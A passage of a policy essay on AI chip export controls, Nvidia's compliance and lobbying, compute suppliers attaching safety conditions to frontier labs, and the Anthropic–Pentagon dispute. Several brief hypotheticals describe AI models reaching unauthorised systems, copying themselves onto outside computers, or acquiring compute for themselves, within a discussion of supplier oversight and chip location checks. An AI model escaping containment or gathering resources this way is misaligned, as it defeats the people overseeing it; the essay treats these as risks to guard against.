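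In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This describes Huang's belief about what Nvidia believed, and it could be true of a company that had noticed several warning signs and never followed them up. Under export law, and in most people's moral judgment, what Nvidia had reason to suspect and what it did to find out matter just as much. The months between the first request for records and the "no sell" listing are the obvious period to examine.

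Huang also announced several reforms:

- Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.
- The board has a new committee to oversee national security and export controls.
- The chief security officer will report directly to Huang.
- Software called Fleet Intelligence will help to detect smuggled chips, partly by identifying where they are.

The board committee is probably the most valuable, because it can examine a customer even if the chief executive has a conflict of interest. A security chief who reports to Huang can get his attention quickly, but would be badly placed to investigate a customer Huang was close to. Huang didn't say in his statement whether the compliance officer can block a sale that the sales department wants. Without that power, the officer could be limited to giving advice.

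The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said that no company can stop smuggling by itself, and that industry and government have to work together. That is surely true, since a company has no power to search a warehouse or arrest anybody. But the government also depends on the company, which has the sales records and can send engineers to inspect the machines.

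### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power doesn't count as exporting it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center anywhere in the world that will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from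 Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

The knowledge test applies at the time of each sale or transfer. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data center takes on Chinese customers later, that change of use also requires a licence, even if whoever has the chips by then took no part in the original sale. Data centers that already had Chinese customers got 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

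Under the rule, a customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If a startup in Singapore belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a company in Beijing, the startup counts as Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Sellers must therefore trace a customer's ownership even if they see no red flags.

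"A lot of computing power" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, at one data center or across several that work as one. A chip's rating is

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits in each number}$$

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it rates about 15,800. This agrees with two other figures. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H100 at almost ten times the export threshold for a single chip, and arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) gives 1,600 as the lowest such threshold. Then

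$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's B300 rates about 60,000, so 200 of them, or fewer than three racks, would be enough.

The limit, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is low by frontier standards. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need about ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order. Megaspeed reportedly imported 17,544 chips in one month, which would be about 23 times the limit even if each chip were no faster than an H100.

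The rule has exemptions. Chinese online shops and social networks can still rent chips for the systems that recommend products and posts. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the chips could be diverted, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

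The bureau will consider licences case by case, so the rule isn't the ban that Egan and Heim opposed. But if officials refuse nearly every application, it could still have the effect they feared, because a Chinese lab that can't rent American chips has more reason to buy Huawei's.

### Three standards of care

How much a supplier should do beyond what the rules require is a separate question. If a cloud company in Malaysia orders 5,000 advanced chips, for example, the seller could follow any of three standards.

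A seller that only obeys the law checks the restricted lists, gets any licence it needs, traces the buyer's owners and ships. A seller that investigates warning signs does the same, but if one of its engineers mentions that the buyer's site has only 2 megawatts of power, enough for about 1,000 of the chips, it asks where the other 4,000 will go. A seller that verifies actively visits the site before shipping, even without a warning sign. It confirms the power supply, delivers 1,000 chips and counts them before it sends more.

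Huang defended the first standard in his statement: "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." This position has much in its favour, as it does when arms makers take it. Clear rules treat every buyer alike, and a company that investigates on its own may act on rumours or on prejudice about a customer's nationality.

But under American export policy, sellers are supposed to notice red flags and use their judgment about them, so a company can't comply fully by waiting for instructions. Nvidia's best decision went further than a narrow reading of Huang's sentence would require. According to Stanciuc, the company said it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told that it didn't, but it had stopped selling to the firm anyway. The defence is also weaker when a company lobbies over export rules or contacts officials investigating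 its customer, because it is then doing more than accepting the government's decisions.

Investigating only when there are warning signs costs little and is fair, since honest customers are rarely investigated. But it works only if somebody notices the sign and wants to report it. A salesperson whose bonus depends on the Malaysian order has good reason not to ask about megawatts, and a supplier that sells through server makers may never meet the engineer who knows about the problem.

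Active verification solves that problem, but customers dislike inspections, and small or new companies find it hardest to prove that they are respectable. Some banks responded to money-laundering rules by closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms, because that was easier than checking them. Chip sellers could similarly refuse to sell to startups in Southeast Asia instead of vetting them.

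Money, at least, isn't much of an obstacle to vetting customers for Nvidia. Its data-center revenue is running at about $430 billion a year, and 0.1% of that would be $430 million, nearly twice the $229 million in the 2024 federal budget for the Treasury unit that polices money laundering across the American financial system.

The standard of vetting, like the duty to ask about danger, should rise with the size of the order. For a few hundred chips, the seller should not only obey the law but also train its staff to recognise warning signs and reward them for reporting them. An order of thousands justifies active verification, particularly if the buyer will rent the chips to others, because the seller then has to find out about the buyer's customers, whom it will never meet.

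### A known buyer can still be a dangerous one

Even perfect vetting of this kind establishes only who the buyer is, where it is and who owns it. An American lab that is about to lose control of a model would pass easily, because it has a registered address, well-known directors and a lawful purpose.

| Customer | Export and ownership checks | What a safety check would add |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud company with unclear owners | Many questions, perhaps a licence | Which labs will train on the chips |
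| Chinese shop renting chips to recommend products | Exempt from the rental rule | Very little |
| American lab training a frontier model | Passes | Nearly everything that matters |

Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company could stop an AI system from acquiring computing power for itself by checking that each customer is a real legal entity. The check wouldn't help if the system was using its own lab's account.

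The 2023 proposal also left room for more. If the government made the labs' voluntary safety promises compulsory, a cloud company could confirm that a customer was following them before it provided the chips. The Biden administration never made those promises binding, and the November 2026 rule doesn't ask about them. A supplier that wanted to check a frontier lab's safety would therefore have to write its own questions, such as these:

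- What dangerous abilities has the lab tested for, and has anyone outside the lab repeated the tests?
- Has any of its models gained access to systems it wasn't supposed to reach? What did the lab change afterwards?
- Could an outsider or a disgruntled employee steal the finished model?
- What test result would make the lab stop this training run, and did it write that down before the run began?
- Who has the authority to stop the run, and does that person's pay depend on finishing it?
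- Has anyone on the safety team objected to the run, and how did the lab respond?
- How soon would the lab tell its supplier and the government about a serious incident?

Some of these answers are as easy to check as a company's ownership, such as whether a lab has a written stopping rule or whether an outside evaluator repeated the tests. Others need expert judgment, and an honest lab can get them wrong. The answers also go out of date faster than a list of shareholders, because a model may gain a new ability during training. A supplier would have to ask again before each large run.

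Suppliers that train their own models shouldn't read a lab's full answers, because a detailed account of a rival's tests and failures would be commercially useful to them. An independent evaluator could read the evidence and tell the supplier only which questions the lab answered adequately.

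## May suppliers refuse to sell, or attach safety conditions to compute?

A lab can refuse to answer a supplier's safety questions, or answer them badly, without breaking any law. American law usually lets the supplier respond by refusing to sell or by setting conditions. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a company acting alone may choose its customers as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. But a supplier must honour the contracts it has signed, so it needs to include its safety conditions in them from the start.

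### From a question to a refusal

Refusing to sell is the most drastic of several possible responses to a risky but lawful lab.

| Response | What the supplier needs to know | What it can enforce | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Which customers are building frontier clusters | An answer before it signs | The lab gives smooth answers that nobody checks |
| Require published safety commitments | What a serious commitment looks like | Publication, and any promises that outsiders can check | The lab makes vague promises, or quietly rewrites them |
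| Require outside evaluation | Which evaluators are competent and independent | A report by a set date | The lab picks a lenient evaluator |
| Stage delivery | Which result should release the next batch | The pace, until the last batch arrives | The lab starts with what it has, or buys elsewhere |
| Suspend service | That the danger is serious and close | A stop, if the supplier controls the machines | It's a false alarm, and the lab's own customers lose service |
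| Refuse | That nothing milder would work | Only its own sales | A less careful lab gets the chips |

The later responses need better evidence because they harm the lab more, but a supplier doesn't have to try them in order. If a lab admits that a model has copied itself onto outside computers, it would make no sense to start by asking for a published policy.

Staged delivery gives a supplier less power over a lab when the first batch is large. Suppose Nvidia delivers 50,000 of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example and withholds the rest until the lab passes an outside containment test. The lab could finish its training run without passing the test, in 70 days instead of 35. With a first batch of 5,000 chips, the run would take 700 days, which gives the lab a much stronger reason to take the test.

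Suspending a training run does limited damage, because the lab can restart from its latest saved copy of the model. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, pausing the whole cluster for a week wastes about $50 million of computing time. The contract could make the cloud company pay for that time if an independent evaluator finds its suspicion unreasonable, which would discourage it from pausing a rival's run on a pretext. The contract could also let the cloud company stop a training run without shutting down the lab's finished models, which other people may depend on.

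If suppliers cut off every lab that disclosed an incident like Anthropic's four break-ins, labs would learn not to disclose incidents. Suppliers would do better to penalise a lab for hiding an incident or failing to fix its cause.

### What the contracts say now

In 2025, the big cloud companies' acceptable-use policies dealt mainly with crime and abuse. Amazon's policy, about a page long, prohibited fraud, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or terrorism, child sexual abuse material, breaking into computers, and spam. Google's list was similar.

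Microsoft also restricts any use that could lead to death, serious injury or severe environmental damage, unless the customer designs its system so that a fault in the cloud service wouldn't endanger people. This restriction seems meant for cases like a hospital device that stops working when Azure does. A lawyer might argue that it also covers a lab that can't contain its model, but that would be a weak basis for cutting off a customer that has promised to spend $250 billion.

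Amazon's separate policy on responsible AI forbids, for example, using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. The policy covers Amazon's AI services, so it mostly doesn't apply to a lab that rents plain servers and runs its own software on them.

None of these standard policies makes access to compute depend on how a lab tests, secures or contains its models. The largest contracts between labs and cloud companies are mostly confidential, so some may include safety conditions that outsiders don't know about.

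Chipmakers can also attach conditions, because their hardware is of little use without their software. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for the software that runs its gaming cards has barred most uses in data centers. The reason is probably commercial, since its data-center chips cost far more. But a similar licence term could require a lab to have its containment tested.

### Checking usage and location

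A supplier can't enforce a condition unless it can tell whether the customer has met it. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding for specified violations. In their scheme, a provider could deny compute to a developer that lacked a required licence, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. A provider could enforce a limit on computing with usage records alone, but it would need an evaluator's report to enforce a condition about safety tests.

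A chipmaker has a harder job because somebody else runs the machines. It can at least check roughly where a chip is:

1. A reference server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

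$$d_{\max} = 200 \times \frac{t}{2}$$

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and network equipment adds delays. Someone who delays the reply on purpose can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer. (Radio links travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would allow 1,500 km.)

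A 10-millisecond reply to a reference server in Singapore is enough to rule out mainland China, because even the island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km away.

Smugglers might leave a computer in Singapore to reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. This would work only if they could extract the chip's key. Otherwise, the computer would have to forward each random number to the chip for signing, and the extra 2,600 km each way would delay the reply by at least 26 milliseconds.

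### What Fleet Intelligence does

NVIDIA first presented its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional way for data centers to keep their chips healthy. A small program on each server sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. The program is open source and can't change the server's settings, according to NVIDIA's technical description. It also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software. That check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

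EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system locates a chip using communication delays and data from the servers. The technical description doesn't explain how the system does this.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the software covered just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the single frontier cluster in the earlier example. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

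A smuggler can switch off the location-checking program or disconnect the chip. Nvidia could treat the lost signal as a warning sign and stop supplying the customer, but the program is read-only, so it can't stop the chip from working. Location checks also find the chip, not its user, so a chip in Singapore can pass every check while a lab in Beijing rents it. The checks also don't test whether an American lab can control its models.

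Safeguards against smuggling can burden honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, supports such safeguards but worries that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced additional compliance requirements (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). His company will gladly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helps customers get approval.

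The privacy objection is more serious for frontier labs. Readings of how hard each chip is working could show when a lab had started a big training run, and Nvidia owns shares in several competing labs. Foreign governments may also suspect American spying. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Open-source code helps, because customers can see what the program collects. Nvidia could reassure them further by separating the location check from the performance readings, which export officials don't need.

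### An off switch in the chip

Remote disabling would be a much stronger tool. In one design, a chip would have to receive a new digitally signed permit every month and would slow down if none arrived.

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, and that there was no such thing as a good secret back door (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). This argument is strongest against secret mechanisms, but customers would have reason to worry about an open one too. If chips needed signed permits to run, anyone who stole the signing key could stop computers in hospitals and banks around the world.

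Cloud companies can already cut off the machines they operate, so most frontier training doesn't need an off switch in the chip. ASML can also reportedly disable its EUV machines in Taiwan remotely. The case for an off switch is stronger for chips that a lab owns and runs itself, or chips shipped to countries where nobody can inspect them. Location checks do much less damage than an off switch if they go wrong, and some members of Congress want to make them compulsory.

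### Refusing alone and refusing together

A supplier that refuses to sell to a lab when its rivals would may just lose the business to one of them. In a shortage it can sell the chips to the next buyer in the queue, but that buyer may be more dangerous. If the first lab had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with the chips and the next has a 2 in 1,000 chance, the refusal doubles the risk. A supplier that sells everything it can make should therefore compare its customers before it turns one away.

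Suppliers could stop labs from shopping around by agreeing on common terms, but such an agreement could violate competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to boycott someone. In the 1930s, American dress designers jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that they couldn't act together to punish the copying, even if it was unlawful.

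A safety motive may not help either. A society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous engineering, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous. Courts accept many industry standards that have real benefits, so suppliers could probably defend a narrow, well-designed safety test. But Google, Amazon and Nvidia would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to cut off a lab, especially one that competes with Google's and Amazon's own models.

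Suppliers have safer ways to cooperate. In 2009 a group of gene-synthesis companies adopted a common method for screening orders, but each company decides for itself whether to fill a suspicious one. Compute suppliers could likewise publish a shared list of questions and each decide how to act on the answers. The government can also approve closer cooperation. The Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, lets companies make voluntary agreements under official supervision and gives them a defence against competition claims when they do.

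Heim and colleagues expect that oversight of the few largest customers would have only a limited effect on competition. This seems optimistic, because several of the companies that would oversee them sell rival models. They also warn that oversight in one country could push AI work into countries with looser rules, so they want governments to adopt it together.

### Are suppliers fit to judge?

The suppliers that understand frontier models best train their own, so they also have the clearest conflicts of interest. A company that only makes chips has fewer conflicts but knows less about what makes a model dangerous. Huang told the Senate in December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Given that admission, few people would want him to decide whether a lab's alignment research is good enough. A supplier can still insist that someone qualified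 review the research.

A supplier can be entitled to set conditions without being an expert. A landlord who knows nothing about explosives may refuse to rent a workshop to a fireworks maker, because the landlord owns the building and the neighbours would be at risk. But this entitlement weakens as the alternatives disappear. If one of 20 landlords refuses, the fireworks maker has to look for another, whereas if TSMC refuses, it decides for nearly the whole industry. People who fear private gatekeepers are worried about this kind of power.

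A supplier could fairly easily defend requiring every frontier lab to pass the same containment test, especially if each lab could choose how to pass it. Demanding that a lab drop a competing product or stop campaigning for AI regulation would be harder to defend, because neither demand protects third parties.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is usually a customer of these suppliers, but in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon it was the supplier setting conditions. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the military had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

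That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's models.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

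Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's Emil Michael insisted afterwards that the label still applied (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

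On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not because Anthropic supported regulation. The two courts therefore disagree about both the government's motive and the danger.

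On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the appeals ruling stands, and the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

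The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, objects to companies that embed themselves in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, which Judge Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic, which had stated its terms openly and offered to leave. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

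OpenAI was more accommodating and reached an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted "any lawful purpose" as the starting point and negotiated similar limits into its contract. Barry reports that critics think these protections are weaker than they look, and that OpenAI had to revise the deal within days.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or access the system after installing it. The government had justified the label partly by saying that Anthropic had a back door, then backed away from that claim. A chipmaker with an off switch couldn't rebut a similar claim. The switch would make its safety conditions more effective, but would also make the company look dangerous to any government that relied on its chips.

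A cloud company that suspended a lab could also end up in a dispute with the government. If the military was using the lab's models, the government could threaten the cloud company's own contracts or try to compel it to restore service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so their executives would have to take the threat seriously.

### What suppliers can require now, and what needs a law

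A supplier can defend several conditions today if it writes them into new contracts and applies them to every lab that orders a frontier cluster. It can require labs to answer its questions, publish a safety policy that includes a rule for stopping, get an outside evaluation before each large training run, and report serious incidents promptly. It can also hold back part of an order until the evaluation is done, and it needs no agreement with competitors to do any of this.

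A cloud company can also reserve the right to pause a job that threatens serious harm, or to withdraw some services, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Location checks on exported chips are defensible too, as long as customers know about them and the software collects only the data it needs.

Other conditions require legislation. Only a legislature has the authority to decide how much risk a lab may impose on the public, and only a law can make every supplier ask the same questions, so that careful suppliers don't lose business to careless ones. Suppliers also need legal protection before they can jointly refuse to supply a lab, and clear privacy rules before they share customers' usage records. An off switch in chips that customers own would need public rules about who controls it and how an owner can appeal a shutdown.

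A law could also protect suppliers from being sued for lost time when they pause a dangerous job in good faith, much as American law protects banks that report suspicious transactions. Until such a law exists, a cloud company with strong evidence of immediate danger should still pause the job, even though it may have to defend that decision in court.

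## Is it wrong for chipmakers to lobby against controls on their products?

Many of the safeguards that suppliers can't provide alone would need new laws, and chipmakers try to influence which laws pass. Nvidia has opposed most of the major chip restrictions that American politicians have proposed since the start of 2025. The First Amendment protects its right to lobby, and legislators who never heard from chipmakers would probably write bad rules. But a company can lobby honestly or dishonestly, and its lobbying affects how far it can hold the government responsible for the results.

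### Nvidia's campaigns since 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Nvidia immediately objected that officials had drafted the rule in secret. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American chipmakers were already losing the Chinese market, and that under the rule "we will be forced to similarly retreat from the rest of the world". The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

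Anthropic had supported the rule. On April 30 it wrote that smugglers were getting chips into China in "prosthetic baby bumps" and in shipments of live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to beat its competitors. Both stories seem to come from real customs seizures, but of ordinary processors and old graphics cards, so Nvidia was right that AI servers aren't smuggled this way. But it was wrong about smuggling in general. Until the Justice Department brought indictments later that year, Huang and Nvidia argued that no AI chips were being smuggled, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Huang conceded the point to the Senate in December 2026.

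The US government repeatedly changed its policy on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 officials began to require a licence for it, which stopped sales to China. In July they agreed to grant licences, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the company shipped few H20s under this arrangement and never paid the 15%, because no law required it (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). Chinese officials had also discouraged companies from buying the chip.

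That August, Nvidia campaigned against "kill switches" in chips. In the autumn it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to Chinese ones. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, called it an "America First amendment". Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist and blamed AI "doomers" for it, which bewildered the bill's Republican supporters. The Senate passed the measure in October as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December.

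Trump met Huang at the White House on December 3, 2025, and announced five days later that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In January 2026, the Commerce Department started considering licences case by case, and Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Nvidia voluntarily stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his return.

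Congress is now considering three other bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling.
- The Match Act would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three chip bills in 2026. By November they were in a package of possible additions to the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, The Straits Times reports. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). None of the three chip bills had become law by mid-November.

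A former congressional staff member described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of the first two. But on November 30, as Huang prepared to appear before Congress, the company said it would support lawmakers' efforts to limit chip transfers (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). The next day, Huang gave a House inquiry a statement that accepted national security boundaries but argued against tighter controls (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026).

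### Other companies' positions and spending

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, were both lobbying the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues instead that the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

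| Company | Position | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against the Diffusion Rule, the GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act | Sales in China and elsewhere |
| AMD | For weaker chip provisions in 2026; said in 2025 it would pay the 15% | Sales in China |
| Microsoft | For a looser Diffusion Rule, but also for the GAIN AI Act | Freedom to build abroad, and first call on scarce chips |
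| Amazon | Reportedly told Senate staff that it supported the GAIN AI Act | First call on scarce chips |
| Anthropic | For the Diffusion Rule, the GAIN AI Act and stricter limits on China | Weaker Chinese competitors |

Every company in the table takes a position that suits it, so Nvidia's self-interest does little to show that its lobbying is wrong. None of these companies was lobbying for people whom an American lab's model might harm. The GAIN AI Act would have moved chips from Chinese buyers to American ones without reducing the total, and none of the three current bills addresses whether an American lab can contain its models.

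In legally required disclosures, Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and roughly $5 million in 2025, while Anthropic's spending rose from about $720,000 to roughly $3 million. Amazon and Microsoft spent far more in 2024, about $19 million and $10 million, but they lobby on many subjects besides chips. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million, which Teter helped run, to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. That total may include money outside Nvidia's own filings.

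Even the largest of Nvidia's figures is small beside the possible reward. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. At Nvidia's latest gross margin of 74.8%, sales on that scale would bring in about $37.4 billion after production costs. A $10.5 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of winning those sales by

$$\frac{\$10.5\text{ million}}{\$37.4\text{ billion}} \approx 0.028\%$$

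or about 1 in 3,600. If nine tenths of the chips would have sold to somebody else anyway, 1 in 360 would still be enough. A company with so much at stake would lobby hard even if its arguments were poor, so lawmakers have to judge the arguments themselves.

### Do controls speed up foreign rivals?

Huang mainly argues that export bans give Huawei a protected home market. Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia pay for Huawei's research instead, and Huawei then competes with Nvidia everywhere else. Barry notes that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, argued for years that China would build its own chipmaking machines if it couldn't buy them.

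Export controls have hurt American companies before. In 1999 the United States began controlling exports of commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons. A European manufacturer responded by building satellites without restricted American parts, which meant China could launch them, and American companies lost market share. Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed in 2013, though not for China.

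ASML's experience suggests the opposite. Chinese factories can't get its EUV machines and still lag behind TSMC's. European satellite makers already had nearly everything they needed to replace the Americans, whereas Huawei can't get the best machines or enough memory. So Huang's argument is strongest when a rival can easily make a substitute, and limits on chipmaking equipment weaken it. That gives anyone who wants chip controls to last a good reason to also support something like the Match Act.

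### Do American standards spread through sales?

Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology" (Huang). Barry, a critic of Huang, explains the argument more fully. If Chinese developers can't use Nvidia's chips, they will design their models for Huawei's, release them for anyone to download, and make Chinese hardware the normal choice in poorer countries. Huang compares this to American telecommunications, which dominated in the 1990s and then declined through a series of concessions that each seemed reasonable.

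Nvidia's history supports part of this argument, since customers who have written software for its chips are reluctant to leave. But selling someone a chip gives the seller little influence over the model they build with it. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that alarmed Washington in January 2025, trained its best-known models on Nvidia hardware and then gave them away. China's leaders also want their companies to stop depending on American chips, and have discouraged them from buying some that were legal to buy. Sales probably delay that shift, but influence that depends on customers who plan to leave is unlikely to last.

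### Do disabling features create security holes?

Good evidence supports Nvidia's objection to off switches. In 2024, Chinese hackers got into the systems that American phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, exploiting access built for the police. An off switch in millions of chips would be an even more attractive target.

But the Chip Security Act doesn't require an off switch, so the argument, though sound against one, doesn't apply to this bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would have companies track chips by inspecting sites, attesting to where the chips are, or having the chips respond to a location signal. None of these methods stops a chip from working, and Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run its own location software.

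### What separates advocacy from wrongdoing

Lobbying is legitimate if the company tells the truth, is open about its interests, respects the government's decision, and leaves in place the rules that its own defence depends on.

Huang's forecast that controls will strengthen Huawei could be honest even if it turns out to be wrong. Nvidia's denial that smuggling existed was different, because it was a claim about present facts that Nvidia was better placed than almost anyone to check. If Nvidia hadn't looked very hard, it should have said so.

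The most troubling example concerns chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, told Congress that the Chip Security Act's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing, and Foster wants his bill to pass. The trade group may also have been thinking of members with less capable engineers. But CBS News reports that Nvidia's Teter was a longtime board member of the group and helped direct its lobbying. If Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade group tell Congress that the requirements might be infeasible when its own staff thought they could be met.

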